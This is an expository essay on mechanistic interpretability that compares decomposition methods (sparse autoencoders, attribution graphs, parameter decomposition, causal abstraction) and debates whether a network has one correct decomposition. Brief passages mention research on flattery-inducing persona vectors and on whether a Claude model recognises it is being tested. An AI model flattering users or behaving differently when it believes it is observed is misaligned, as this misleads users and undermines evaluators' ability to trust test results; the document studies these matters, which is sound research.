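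This looks like repeated decomposition, because it divides activity into features and then divides the features into patterns. It also goes in the opposite direction from splitting, since "scientist" is a broader category than "Einstein". "Scientist" is part of what the "Einstein" feature represents, as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor, rather than a simpler task that contributes to a larger one. Such parts could still matter to an explanation, for example if later layers used the "Germany" pattern on its own to answer a question about Einstein's birthplace. Reconstructing the direction does not show that any later layer does this. Testing it would require changing the "Germany" pattern alone and seeing which answers changed.

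Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary's size to suit their purpose. This is reasonable advice for choosing a level of detail, but it also means that we cannot use dictionary size to determine where a decomposition has reached its smallest parts.

### From features to steps

In 2025, Anthropic published a method that connects features into a sequence of steps. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates the network's blocks of ordinary units. Each of its features responds to the activity at one layer and contributes to the output of the blocks at that layer and later layers. For a given prompt, the researchers could calculate how much each feature directly contributed to other features and to the next word. They called the resulting diagram an *attribution graph*.

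In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model did not depend entirely on the two-step path through Texas.

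Another prompt was the sum 36 + 59. One group of features represented a rough estimate of the total, near 92. Another group responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum. Schools teach a different method, carrying the 1, and the model generated a description of that method when asked how it had worked out the answer.

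In both cases the parts divide the work of the whole into easier jobs, which the division of Einstein into scientist and German does not do. Estimating a total and looking up a last digit are each simpler than adding exactly, and together they explain how the model gets the right answer. They might also explain mistakes, because an estimate that was too far off would give an answer that was wrong by ten but had the right last digit.

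The parts in the published explanations, however, are groups of the features that the transcoder finds. A graph may contain many features related to Texas, which the researchers grouped by hand under one label. By Woodward's condition, such grouping is harmless when the differences among the Texas features do not affect the answer once we know how active the group is. Suppressing the whole group shows that the group matters, but it does not test whether its members are interchangeable. In any case, the explanation became intelligible when the researchers combined the smallest parts they had into larger ones.

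Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what was satisfying, and the examples they describe in detail are successes. For the remaining prompts, we cannot tell whether the model has no simple steps or the method missed them. One known gap is that the graphs don't explain why each head draws on the positions it does. A graph of this kind would leave out the most important thing to explain in Wang and colleagues' sentence, which was why the name movers drew on "Mary".

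### Dividing the weights

A transcoder also replaces the network's own machinery, and the replacement can produce the right output in a different way. *Parameter decomposition* avoids this problem by dividing the network's weights instead of its activity. Earlier versions had recovered known mechanisms in toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a new version, called VPD, to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Four of the eight researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI systems work internally.

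VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, or *subcomponents*:

*W* ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Given an input **x**, a subcomponent measures how much of the pattern **v** the input contains and adds that much of the pattern **u** to the output. Endlessly many sets of subcomponents add up to the original weight matrix, so the method looks for a set in which as few subcomponents as possible are necessary for any given word.

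Removing all the apparently unnecessary subcomponents at once can miss necessary ones whose effects cancel. If one adds 3 to some quantity and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does. To prevent this, an auxiliary network gives each subcomponent an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each word, and training multiplies the subcomponent by a number between *g* and 1. The model's output should barely change, whatever these numbers are. Some are random, and others come from a search for the combination that changes the output most.

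The same requirement discourages splitting. If the method replaced one real subcomponent with several narrow copies and marked only one as necessary for each word, the search could leave the other copies switched on, making the output too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of features in their transcoders grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

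VPD's main decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each position in a text. With only the necessary subcomponents switched on, the model predicted text worse than the original model, about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The decomposition withstood a short search for damaging combinations fairly well, but a longer search broke it completely.

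### Operations that cross heads

The attention layers provide the most direct challenge to the older circuits. In the second layer of Bushnaq and colleagues' model, one head draws mostly on the previous word, and someone following Wang and colleagues' approach might well label it a previous token head. VPD attributes the behaviour to a pair of subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, that extend across several heads. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent words fell sharply in all the heads that had given those words much weight. In this model, then, the head was performing part of an operation that several heads carry out together. We can't infer the same about GPT-2 small, but a role that researchers find by testing whole heads may be only part of a wider operation.

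Other subcomponents are more specific. One in the query matrix responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one in the key matrix responds to "it", so together they detect phrases such as "it is". The verb subcomponent also responds strongly to "was" in "he was", but it is usually unnecessary there because the key subcomponents it works with do not respond to "he". So it is clear how the verb subcomponent operates, but its contribution depends on the key subcomponents.

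The pair also sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that detecting such phrases helps the model predict what follows, but they did not trace how later layers use the result. The function of these subcomponents is well described, but their role in the model's use of language is still conjecture.

### Six parts or a hundred and fifty

The clearest comparison between a short explanation and a complete one uses the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the subcomponents that were enough to produce "her" with everything else switched off. They then looked for the subcomponents that had to be fully on for the model to keep producing "her" even when a search set how far the rest were switched on.

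| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with the rest off | With the rest in a damaging combination |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | less than 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents are easy to understand. Four form a path that carries information about being female from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to "lost" and favour pronouns. With only these six, the model gives "her" a higher probability than it normally does. However, some of the other subcomponents favour different words, and the six cannot counteract them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore consider the short account unfaithful to what the model does, and suspect that many circuits published by other researchers have the same fault.

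They are right that six subcomponents do not explain why the model says "her" rather than any of thousands of other words, but they better explain why it says "her" rather than "his". Removing a single subcomponent from the female path made "his" the most probable word. For "The prince lost", the model again needed only six subcomponents, and when the researchers ran the princess sentence through those six, it produced "his". They suggest that the model uses male pronouns by default. These results help explain how the model chooses pronouns, and most of the 150 subcomponents would add nothing to that explanation.

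Some subcomponents are necessary for nearly everything the model does. The ones that carry the information "female" from "princess" to "lost" also carry information from any other word that comes just before. In another prompt, "< u , v >", the model has to close an angle bracket. Removing either of two subcomponents in the blocks of ordinary units lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.158 or 0.243, and the model shifted towards other closing marks, such as a round bracket. These subcomponents therefore help to determine *which* bracket to close. A subcomponent in the last attention layer is more general. Removing it also destroyed the prediction, but probably because it sets the usual size of the activity that many later parts receive. If so, it is necessary for the prediction but does not explain which bracket the model chooses, just as the brain's blood supply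 is necessary for recognising people but does not explain whom we recognise.

### "The model's own terms"

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents VPD as a step towards explaining computation "in the model's own terms", without imposing abstractions from outside. The claim has some force because the subcomponents are pieces of the model's actual weights, and researchers can use them to change what the model does. Six of them respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one so that it promoted the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained an adjustment to the same matrix on just ten examples. This adjustment disturbed the words around each emoticon less than their edit did, but other text more.

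Still, the researchers decided that each subcomponent should only measure one pattern and add another, and that a good decomposition uses few subcomponents at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that their way of rewarding simplicity is the best one. It is a separate question whether other choices would give an equally good decomposition. The first decision also determines where the division stops, because the method has nothing simpler to divide a subcomponent into. VPD therefore ends with subcomponents that still have functions, but partly because its designers chose that kind.

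The descriptions of what the subcomponents do depend even more on people. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, warn that simplified accounts of a language model bring in abstractions that readers may mistake for the model's own. For example, one of the four subcomponents in the path for "princess" responds to female names and to sentences about women, but also in a range of other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. Its label, as part of a path for femaleness, comes from the pronoun that the researchers set out to explain. The label describes what the subcomponent contributes to the "princess" sentence, but the same weights do something else in a chemistry paper.

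## Whether a neural network has one correct decomposition

A network can be decomposed into attention heads, learned features or pieces of the weights. Some researchers expect better methods to reveal which decomposition is right, while others doubt that there is only one right decomposition. If several are equally good, a component that appears in only one of them has its function only relative to that decomposition.

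### Realists and pluralists

Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim of decomposition as "carving neural networks at their joints". The metaphor comes from Plato, who compared good classification to skilled butchery. An animal's joints exist whether or not the butcher finds them, and realists think the same is true of a trained network's structure.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend this view. They argue that a network can handle inputs that were not in its training data only because it has learned some of the structure of the world. They call the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of these learned structures its *ur-explanation*. A researcher's explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation, so a faithful explanation has to predict the network's activity at every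 layer as well as its output.

They define mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for mechanisms inside trained networks, as the search for explanations with four properties:

- *Model-level*: they concern the network itself, not a larger system such as a chatbot with a search tool.
- *Ontic*: they refer to things that really exist in the network.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: they follow the causal steps from input to output without gaps.
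- *Falsifiable*: they make predictions that could turn out wrong.

The word "ontic" makes the definition realist. An explanation that relied on a convenient fiction, like the infinitely fast links in JIM, would not qualify.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the assumption that a network has a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating any of these as the correct level. Similarly, detecting deception by a network may require a different decomposition from controlling its outputs. They suggest that feature splitting looks like a defect only if we assume there is one correct set of features. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so one that wrongly predicts the effects of interventions would still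 fail.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends on an interpreter's existing concepts and goals, including how much precision she needs. But they still think each network has a single ur-explanation. The remaining disagreement is over whether the network itself determines which decomposition is correct once we have chosen a purpose and a level of detail.

### Causal abstraction, with a sum of three numbers

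To decide whether a neural network has one correct decomposition, we need a standard for when a simple description of it is correct. The most exact standard is *causal abstraction*, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined in 2019 and Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks. Roughly, a simple model is an abstraction of a network if interventions on the model have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

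Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It has two hidden units, one with activity *a* + *b* and one with activity *c*, and an output unit that adds them. Someone proposes a high-level model of the network, an algorithm that first adds *a* and *b* to get a subtotal *S*, then adds *c*. We also need a mapping τ from the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables. τ sets *S* to the activity of the first hidden unit, *c* to that of the second and the total to that of the output unit.

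Given 1, 2 and 3, the network has hidden activities of 3 and 3 and outputs 6. Given 4, 5 and 9, its first hidden unit has an activity of 9. We can copy that 9 into the first run and work out the result in two ways.

- *Intervene, then map.* Set the unit to 9 and let the network finish. It outputs 12, and τ translates this state as *S* = 9 with a total of 12.
- *Map, then intervene.* Translate the original run first, which gives *S* = 3 and a total of 6. Then set *S* to 9 in the algorithm and finish the sum, which again gives 12.

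The condition for causal abstraction is that the two routes always agree:

τ(*J*(*h*)) = *I*(τ(*h*))

Here *h* is the network's state in the original run, *J* is the change to the network with its later effects, and *I* is the matching change to the algorithm with its later effects. Copying a value from another run in this way is an *interchange intervention*. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. A score of 1 means the prediction never fails, though researchers usually have to estimate the score from a sample.

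A rival algorithm adds *b* and *c* first and then adds *a*. Both algorithms give the same totals, so we cannot tell them apart by the network's outputs alone. But a swap should give a different result under the rival algorithm. In the second run, *b* + *c* is 14, so copying this subtotal into the first run should give 1 + 14 = 15. The table shows the swap results for our network and for another network, whose three hidden units copy *a*, *b* and *c* and whose output unit adds all three at once.

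| Algorithm | Predicted total after the swap | Network with units for *a* + *b* and *c* | Network with units for *a*, *b* and *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* first | 12 | 12, if we copy the first unit | 12, if we copy the units for *a* and *b* |
| *b* + *c* first | 15 | 12, 12 or 18, depending on which units we copy | 15, if we copy the units for *b* and *c* |

A different mapping would not make the rival algorithm fit the two-unit network. The hidden activities are the same for 1, 2, 3 as for 2, 1, 3, so any given change to them has the same effect in both cases, but the algorithm requires different results, 15 and 16. Causal abstraction can therefore rule out an algorithm that gets every sum right, whatever the investigator's purpose.

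However, both algorithms pass every test of this kind in the three-unit network. Both are true if each is taken to mean only that the total depends on two of the numbers through their sum. But if each is taken to mean that the network computes a subtotal before adding the remaining number, they are incompatible and both are false.

Real networks often spread a variable over several units. Suppose the two hidden units had activities *a* + *b* + 2*c* and *a* + *b* − 2*c*. Neither unit's activity equals *a* + *b*, but half their sum does, and adding 6 to both units would raise this subtotal by 6 without changing *c*. Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search* to find such arrangements. It trains a reversible mapping from a layer's activity to new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between runs, and converts the result back into activity. In the original version,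 the mapping has to be linear, so it can rotate the axes but not bend them.

### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, for example as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

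They searched for explanations in the two ways that researchers use with larger networks. Starting from circuits, they identified every part of the network that still computed XOR perfectly when they removed the rest. They then looked for ways to describe each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activity. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 such interpretations each. Starting from algorithms, they took only two for XOR and looked for places in the network where the intermediate steps might occur. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including at least one for each algorithm.

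When Méloux and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

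These totals include many explanations that hardly conflict. Consider a unit whose activity is the sum of two inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if we count anything above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". Both descriptions are accurate. A realist can reasonably say that the unit computes a sum and that the ambiguity comes from insisting on logic gates. Two circuits also count as different if one merely includes a connection that the other lacks.

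Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way but propose different algorithms, or locate the same algorithm in different places. Two different algorithms proposed for XOR in one network meet this condition. But they might still resemble the two ways of adding three numbers, which both describe how the output depends on the hidden units without describing a sequence of steps that the network goes through.

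### Mappings that do the network's work

In these small networks, Méloux and colleagues assigned each step of an algorithm to particular units. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the mapping between algorithm and network be arbitrarily complicated. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The most important condition is that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input. The others are that the possible inputs form a countable set, that for each possible output every layer has some state that would lead to it, and that the network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. The theorem covers interventions that use values arising from actual inputs, as in our example.

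If a hidden state identifies the input, such a mapping, if sufficiently complicated, can compute the algorithm's output after a swap and then select a network state that leads to that output. The algorithm would then be in the mapping, not in the network. The theorem does not apply to our two-unit adder because its hidden units cannot distinguish 1, 2, 3 from 2, 1, 3.

Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice, on the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm works out the order of the names and then chooses the name that should come next. With a non-linear mapping, the algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained language models with random weights. They could also align it, somewhat less accurately, with two small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

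In a model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear mappings rose as the model learned the task and came close to 1 only when training was complete. A high score is therefore informative when the mapping is linear, but means very little when the mapping is unrestricted.

The restriction is hard to justify. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping would miss. But once we allow non-linear mappings, nobody has a principled rule for how complicated they may be. The theorem is also about which mappings exist, and doesn't guarantee that researchers can find them. In another of their tasks, one algorithm scored only about 50% even with a non-linear mapping. They suggest this was probably because the mapping was too small.

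### Different circuits for the same names

Experiments with the same sentences have given evidence that the decomposition of a trained language model is not unique. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for sub-networks of GPT-2 that score the right name above the wrong one when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sub-networks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always scored the right name higher, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections found in either.

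Chen and colleagues say that an overlap of 4.1% is close to chance, but it is about twice what chance would produce. By their figures, the model has about 32,500 connections, so two random sets the size of these sub-networks would share about 46. The sub-networks share 96, even though the search discouraged sharing. When Chen and colleagues removed the first sub-network, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing, although 1,193 of the second sub-network's 1,289 connections remained. The second sub-network evidently could not take over in the damaged model, either because the shared connections mattered or because the rest of the model interfered.

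Other results make it hard to argue that the shared connections are the real circuit. As Chen and colleagues collected 20 successful sub-networks, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a sub-network with only three connections, and could still find good sub-networks after excluding any one of the three. They conclude that many partly redundant mechanisms perform the task together.

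Realists can accept that conclusion, since it is itself a claim about how the network is organised. A sub-network that works alone shows what its connections can do, which may not be what they do in the intact model, as with Bushnaq and colleagues' six subcomponents for "her". So Chen and colleagues' results count strongly against each task having one small circuit, but the one correct decomposition could be large and redundant.

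Realists could also perhaps count two circuits that carry out the same algorithm as two cases of one explanation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence for two models, they make variants of each by changing parts outside its circuit. They then check how often a model's internal activity is closer to its own variant's than to the other model's. The models' *congruity* is 0 if this is always the case, and 1 if it is the case half the time, which means the variants provide no way to tell the models apart.

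Sun and Toneva tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting to find duplicates, and built 100 networks for each program. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the task with the names, it averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 language models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different circuits.

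These results suggest there are facts about which algorithm a network uses, and that some differences between algorithms are larger than others. But to make the variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts lay outside the circuit. If Chen and colleagues are right, a connection outside one good circuit may be part of another. Sun and Toneva also define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found equivalence breaks down without one.

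### Compatible descriptions and rival claims

A realist can accept that a network has many true descriptions. A description of the heads in the name circuit and a description of their matrices can both be true, because the matrices are parts of the heads. Williams and colleagues' comparison with ecosystems and cells also involves different levels, so it does not refute realism. Even decompositions that cut across each other can both be accurate, as those into nerve cells and electric fields may be in Dewhurst and Isaac's example.

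Two explanations threaten realism only if they make conflicting claims about the same level and nothing about the network favours either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention a possible case in *Evaluating Explanations*. Two groups, one led by Bilal Chughtai and the other by Dashiell Stander, published seemingly valid explanations of the same model but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. This alone does not refute realism, since at least one of the explanations could be wrong.

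In biology, we would expect further discoveries to settle such a dispute. But researchers already know every weight in an artificial network and can calculate the effect of any change. If two explanations agreed about the effects of every possible intervention, no undiscovered fact about the network could make one true and the other false. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

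The published tests are much narrower than that. Chen and colleagues judge a sub-network by which of two names it scores higher, and interchange interventions usually copy only values that arise from the task's own inputs. Many explanations that do equally well on these tests would probably predict different results for other inputs or larger changes. The results show that researchers' usual standards do not select one explanation, but this does not establish that the network itself fails to determine one.

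### Whether stricter standards restore uniqueness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation predict activity at every layer excludes some of the alternatives. In the three-unit adder, an explanation that mentions only *b* + *c* cannot predict the separate activities of the units for *b* and *c*, but the explanation that the network adds all three numbers at once can. If we wanted only to predict activity, though, the best explanation would be a list of every calculation in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that such a list explains very little, so they also value simplicity.

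Simplicity can be measured in several ways. An ordinary sparse autoencoder uses a sparsity penalty, while Ayonrinde and two colleagues proposed counting the bits needed to describe the activity. Picking out one feature takes 10 bits with a dictionary of 1,024 features and 20 bits with a dictionary of about a million, so the larger dictionary gives a shorter description only if it saves more bits elsewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that this method avoids unwanted feature splitting and makes the explanation unique. If so, it is unique under that measure of simplicity, and another measure could give a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation even in their small networks.

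Another of their standards, which they take from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a good explanation should be hard to vary. For an explanation *E*, they define this as being at a local maximum of

log(accuracy of *E*) − complexity of *E*

so that any small change makes the explanation less accurate or more complicated without enough compensation. There can be many local maxima. The two algorithms with subtotals for the three-unit adder are mirror images of each other, so they have the same accuracy and complexity, and no score of this kind can favour one over the other.

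They also recommend explanations that use the same parts for several tasks, which has some experimental support. When Méloux and colleagues trained one small network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each additional gate, up to four gates, presumably because parts that serve several tasks have to work for all of them. GPT-2 still had many circuits for choosing a name, even though language models learn a vast range of tasks, which should also reduce the number of explanations.

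Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most promising way to evaluate an explanation is to convert it into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. Checking every input gives the strongest guarantee but makes the proof very long, so researchers still have to decide how much guaranteed accuracy to give up for a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

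Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument that the ur-explanation is unique does not depend on these standards. They adapt Hilary Putnam's defence of scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They argue that it would likewise be a remarkable coincidence if an explanation predicted a network's activity at every layer, and the effects of interventions on it, without roughly matching the ur-explanation. This gives us a reason to think that such an explanation describes something real, but not that only one explanation could succeed. The argument also depends on success being hard to achieve. With an unrestricted mapping, even a network with random weights passes the test, so passing it would not be a remarkable coincidence.

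Stricter standards therefore leave fewer acceptable decompositions, but still more than one. Some facts still do not depend on anyone's purpose. For example, no part of the two-unit adder holds *b* + *c*. But a researcher who says that a particular component helps a network choose "Mary" can't just show that a circuit containing it works. She also has to check whether the component has that role in the other circuits that pass the same tests and, if it doesn't, explain why her circuit is the better description.

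## Whether psychological descriptions of a network hold at the level of its parts

A language model completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". We might say that the model thought of a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This description could refer to what a component does, such as passing information about spiders to later layers. It could describe the whole network but no single part, just as eye position in Seung's model corresponds only to a state of the whole network. Or "spider" could be a label for a pattern of activity that tends to accompany such answers but doesn't help produce them.

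### Where to start describing a network

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should start from a network's high-level properties. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to measure what each neuron contributes to a thought. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could compress a model with terabytes of weights into about a paragraph. Any explanation that short would leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

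Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with examples of disappointing results. In 2023, researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns of activity across many units that are associated with a property such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

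The argument about compression is strong against attempts to explain everything a model does, but weaker against an explanation of one capacity, which can be short, as Bushnaq and colleagues' account of "her" and "his" was. Representation engineering also studies parts in a broad sense, because researchers can change a pattern across many units while leaving the rest of the network alone.

A mechanistic explanation also does not have to start with the smallest parts. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, which predates Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, Kästner and Crook (2024) recommend studying trained networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would divide a capacity into simpler functions, assign these to parts, test the assignments by experiment, and repeat this to get functional descriptions at several levels. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches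 images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary testing had not predicted this mistake, but it was easy to explain once researchers had found units in CLIP that respond to both pictures and writing. These units are parts of the network, and what they respond to can be described at a fairly high level.

Kästner and Crook want to know how a network's components work together, whether or not the components' roles have everyday names. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2025 that researchers should look for a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as its beliefs and goals. A propositional attitude is an attitude towards a proposition, such as believing that a bag contains popcorn or wanting that to be true. Researchers therefore couldn't find one in a network just by listing the active concepts.

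Google DeepMind's interpretability team has become less concerned with complete explanations of any kind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, the team reports that it has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it can check on proxy tasks, which stand in for a practical goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave the example of Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which simply adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

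The usefulness of a psychological term does not settle what the term refers to, although usefulness is a good basis for choosing between tools. For example, a falling barometer is useful for predicting a storm, even though turning the needle back would not stop the storm.

### Interventions that separate a component from a label

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits such as a tendency to flatter. If adding the direction for flattery makes a model flatter people more, the direction can cause flattery and doesn't just indicate it. But the experiment does not show that the model's ordinary flattery depends on that direction. Researchers could test this by keeping activity along the direction at its usual level while giving the model prompts that invite flattery. If the model still flattered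 people, the direction would be able to produce flattery but would not be the component that normally produces it.

The table gives the results to expect in clear cases.

| What the direction is | Change only this direction | Hold it fixed and change the rest |
|---|---|---|
| A component with its own role | the behaviour changes as the term predicts | the behaviour hardly changes |
| One contributor among many | some of the behaviour changes | much of the behaviour still changes |
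| Only a correlate | nothing relevant changes | the behaviour changes as before |

A psychological term may still describe the whole network even if the direction only correlates with the behaviour. Flattery, for example, covers many behaviours, such as praising bad poems and agreeing with mistaken claims. Suppose changes to any of several parts made all these behaviours more or less common together, and holding one part fixed did not block the effects of changing the others. We could then reasonably call flattery a property of the network's organisation. If the behaviours varied separately, the word would be a convenient summary of them.

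### Finding the words a model might say

The most detailed evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), an Anthropic study of the company's own models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used a method called the *Jacobian lens* to look for activity that makes a model more likely to output a particular word, either immediately or later.

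Let **h** be the list of numbers at some position in a middle layer. A small change to **h** affects the lists in the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these effects for a thousand texts and averaged them:

*J* = average of ∂**h**_final / ∂**h**

This gives one matrix *J* for each layer. The model's own matrix *W*_U turns the final list into a score for every word in its vocabulary, so each row of *W*_U*J* is a direction in the middle layer that corresponds to one word. On average over many contexts, activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider". Averaging matters because a pattern might promote the word in a single text for reasons specific to that text.

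To test whether such a direction affects the answer, the researchers swapped the amounts of activity along the directions for two words. Suppose, for simplicity, that the directions for "spider" and "ant" are perpendicular and that the activity extends 3 units along the first and 0.5 along the second. After the swap, it extends 0.5 units along the first and 3 along the second, and everything else in the list stays the same. In the sentence about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6".

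They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The model's top answer fitted the new intermediate in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate words took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, so the model seems to use the intermediate before it computes the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap changes the answer directly, which could happen if the direction for "spider" contained a little of the direction for "8".

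### Whether the directions carry the effect

These swaps correspond to the first test in the table. The second test required a way to find a concept without the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's average activity for prompts that involved the concept and subtracted its average for other concepts. They then divided the result into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce, which they call the *J-space* part, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in an experiment where the model had to think of, say, a sport and then name it, and only 10–15% in an experiment with questions that needed an intermediate step.

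| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest reports | New answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Changing the remainder alone had some effect on the answers, but most of it disappeared when the researchers kept the relevant lens directions at their original values. The remainder had apparently affected the answers mostly through those directions. This is close to Woodward's conditional irrelevance, because once we know the J-space part, the rest of the concept's representation makes little further difference to the answer.

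So in these tasks "spider" names something with its own, fairly specific causal role. It makes information about spiders available to whatever calculation comes next. To test how general this role is, the researchers applied the same swap of "France" for "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and the model answered for China. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps put the right new answer first. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The lens may not capture how the model represents small numbers, or the model may calculate with them in some other way.

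### One direction, relevant in some tasks only

The same direction can be a component in one task and only a correlate in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When they asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the text. The word "Spanish" had been about equally prominent in the lens in all these tasks.

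A researcher who only recorded the model's activity while it continued the passage would have found a clear representation of Spanish and might have concluded that it explained the Spanish output. The swap rules out that explanation. The model must represent the language in some form to keep writing in it, so presumably it uses a representation in a different part of its activity.

Counting the characters in a line gives an even clearer contrast. When the model continued a passage with lines of a certain width, it broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the width, it answered "46", and numbers did appear. When the researchers swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, the answer changed to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S". The swap did not change where the model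 broke lines.

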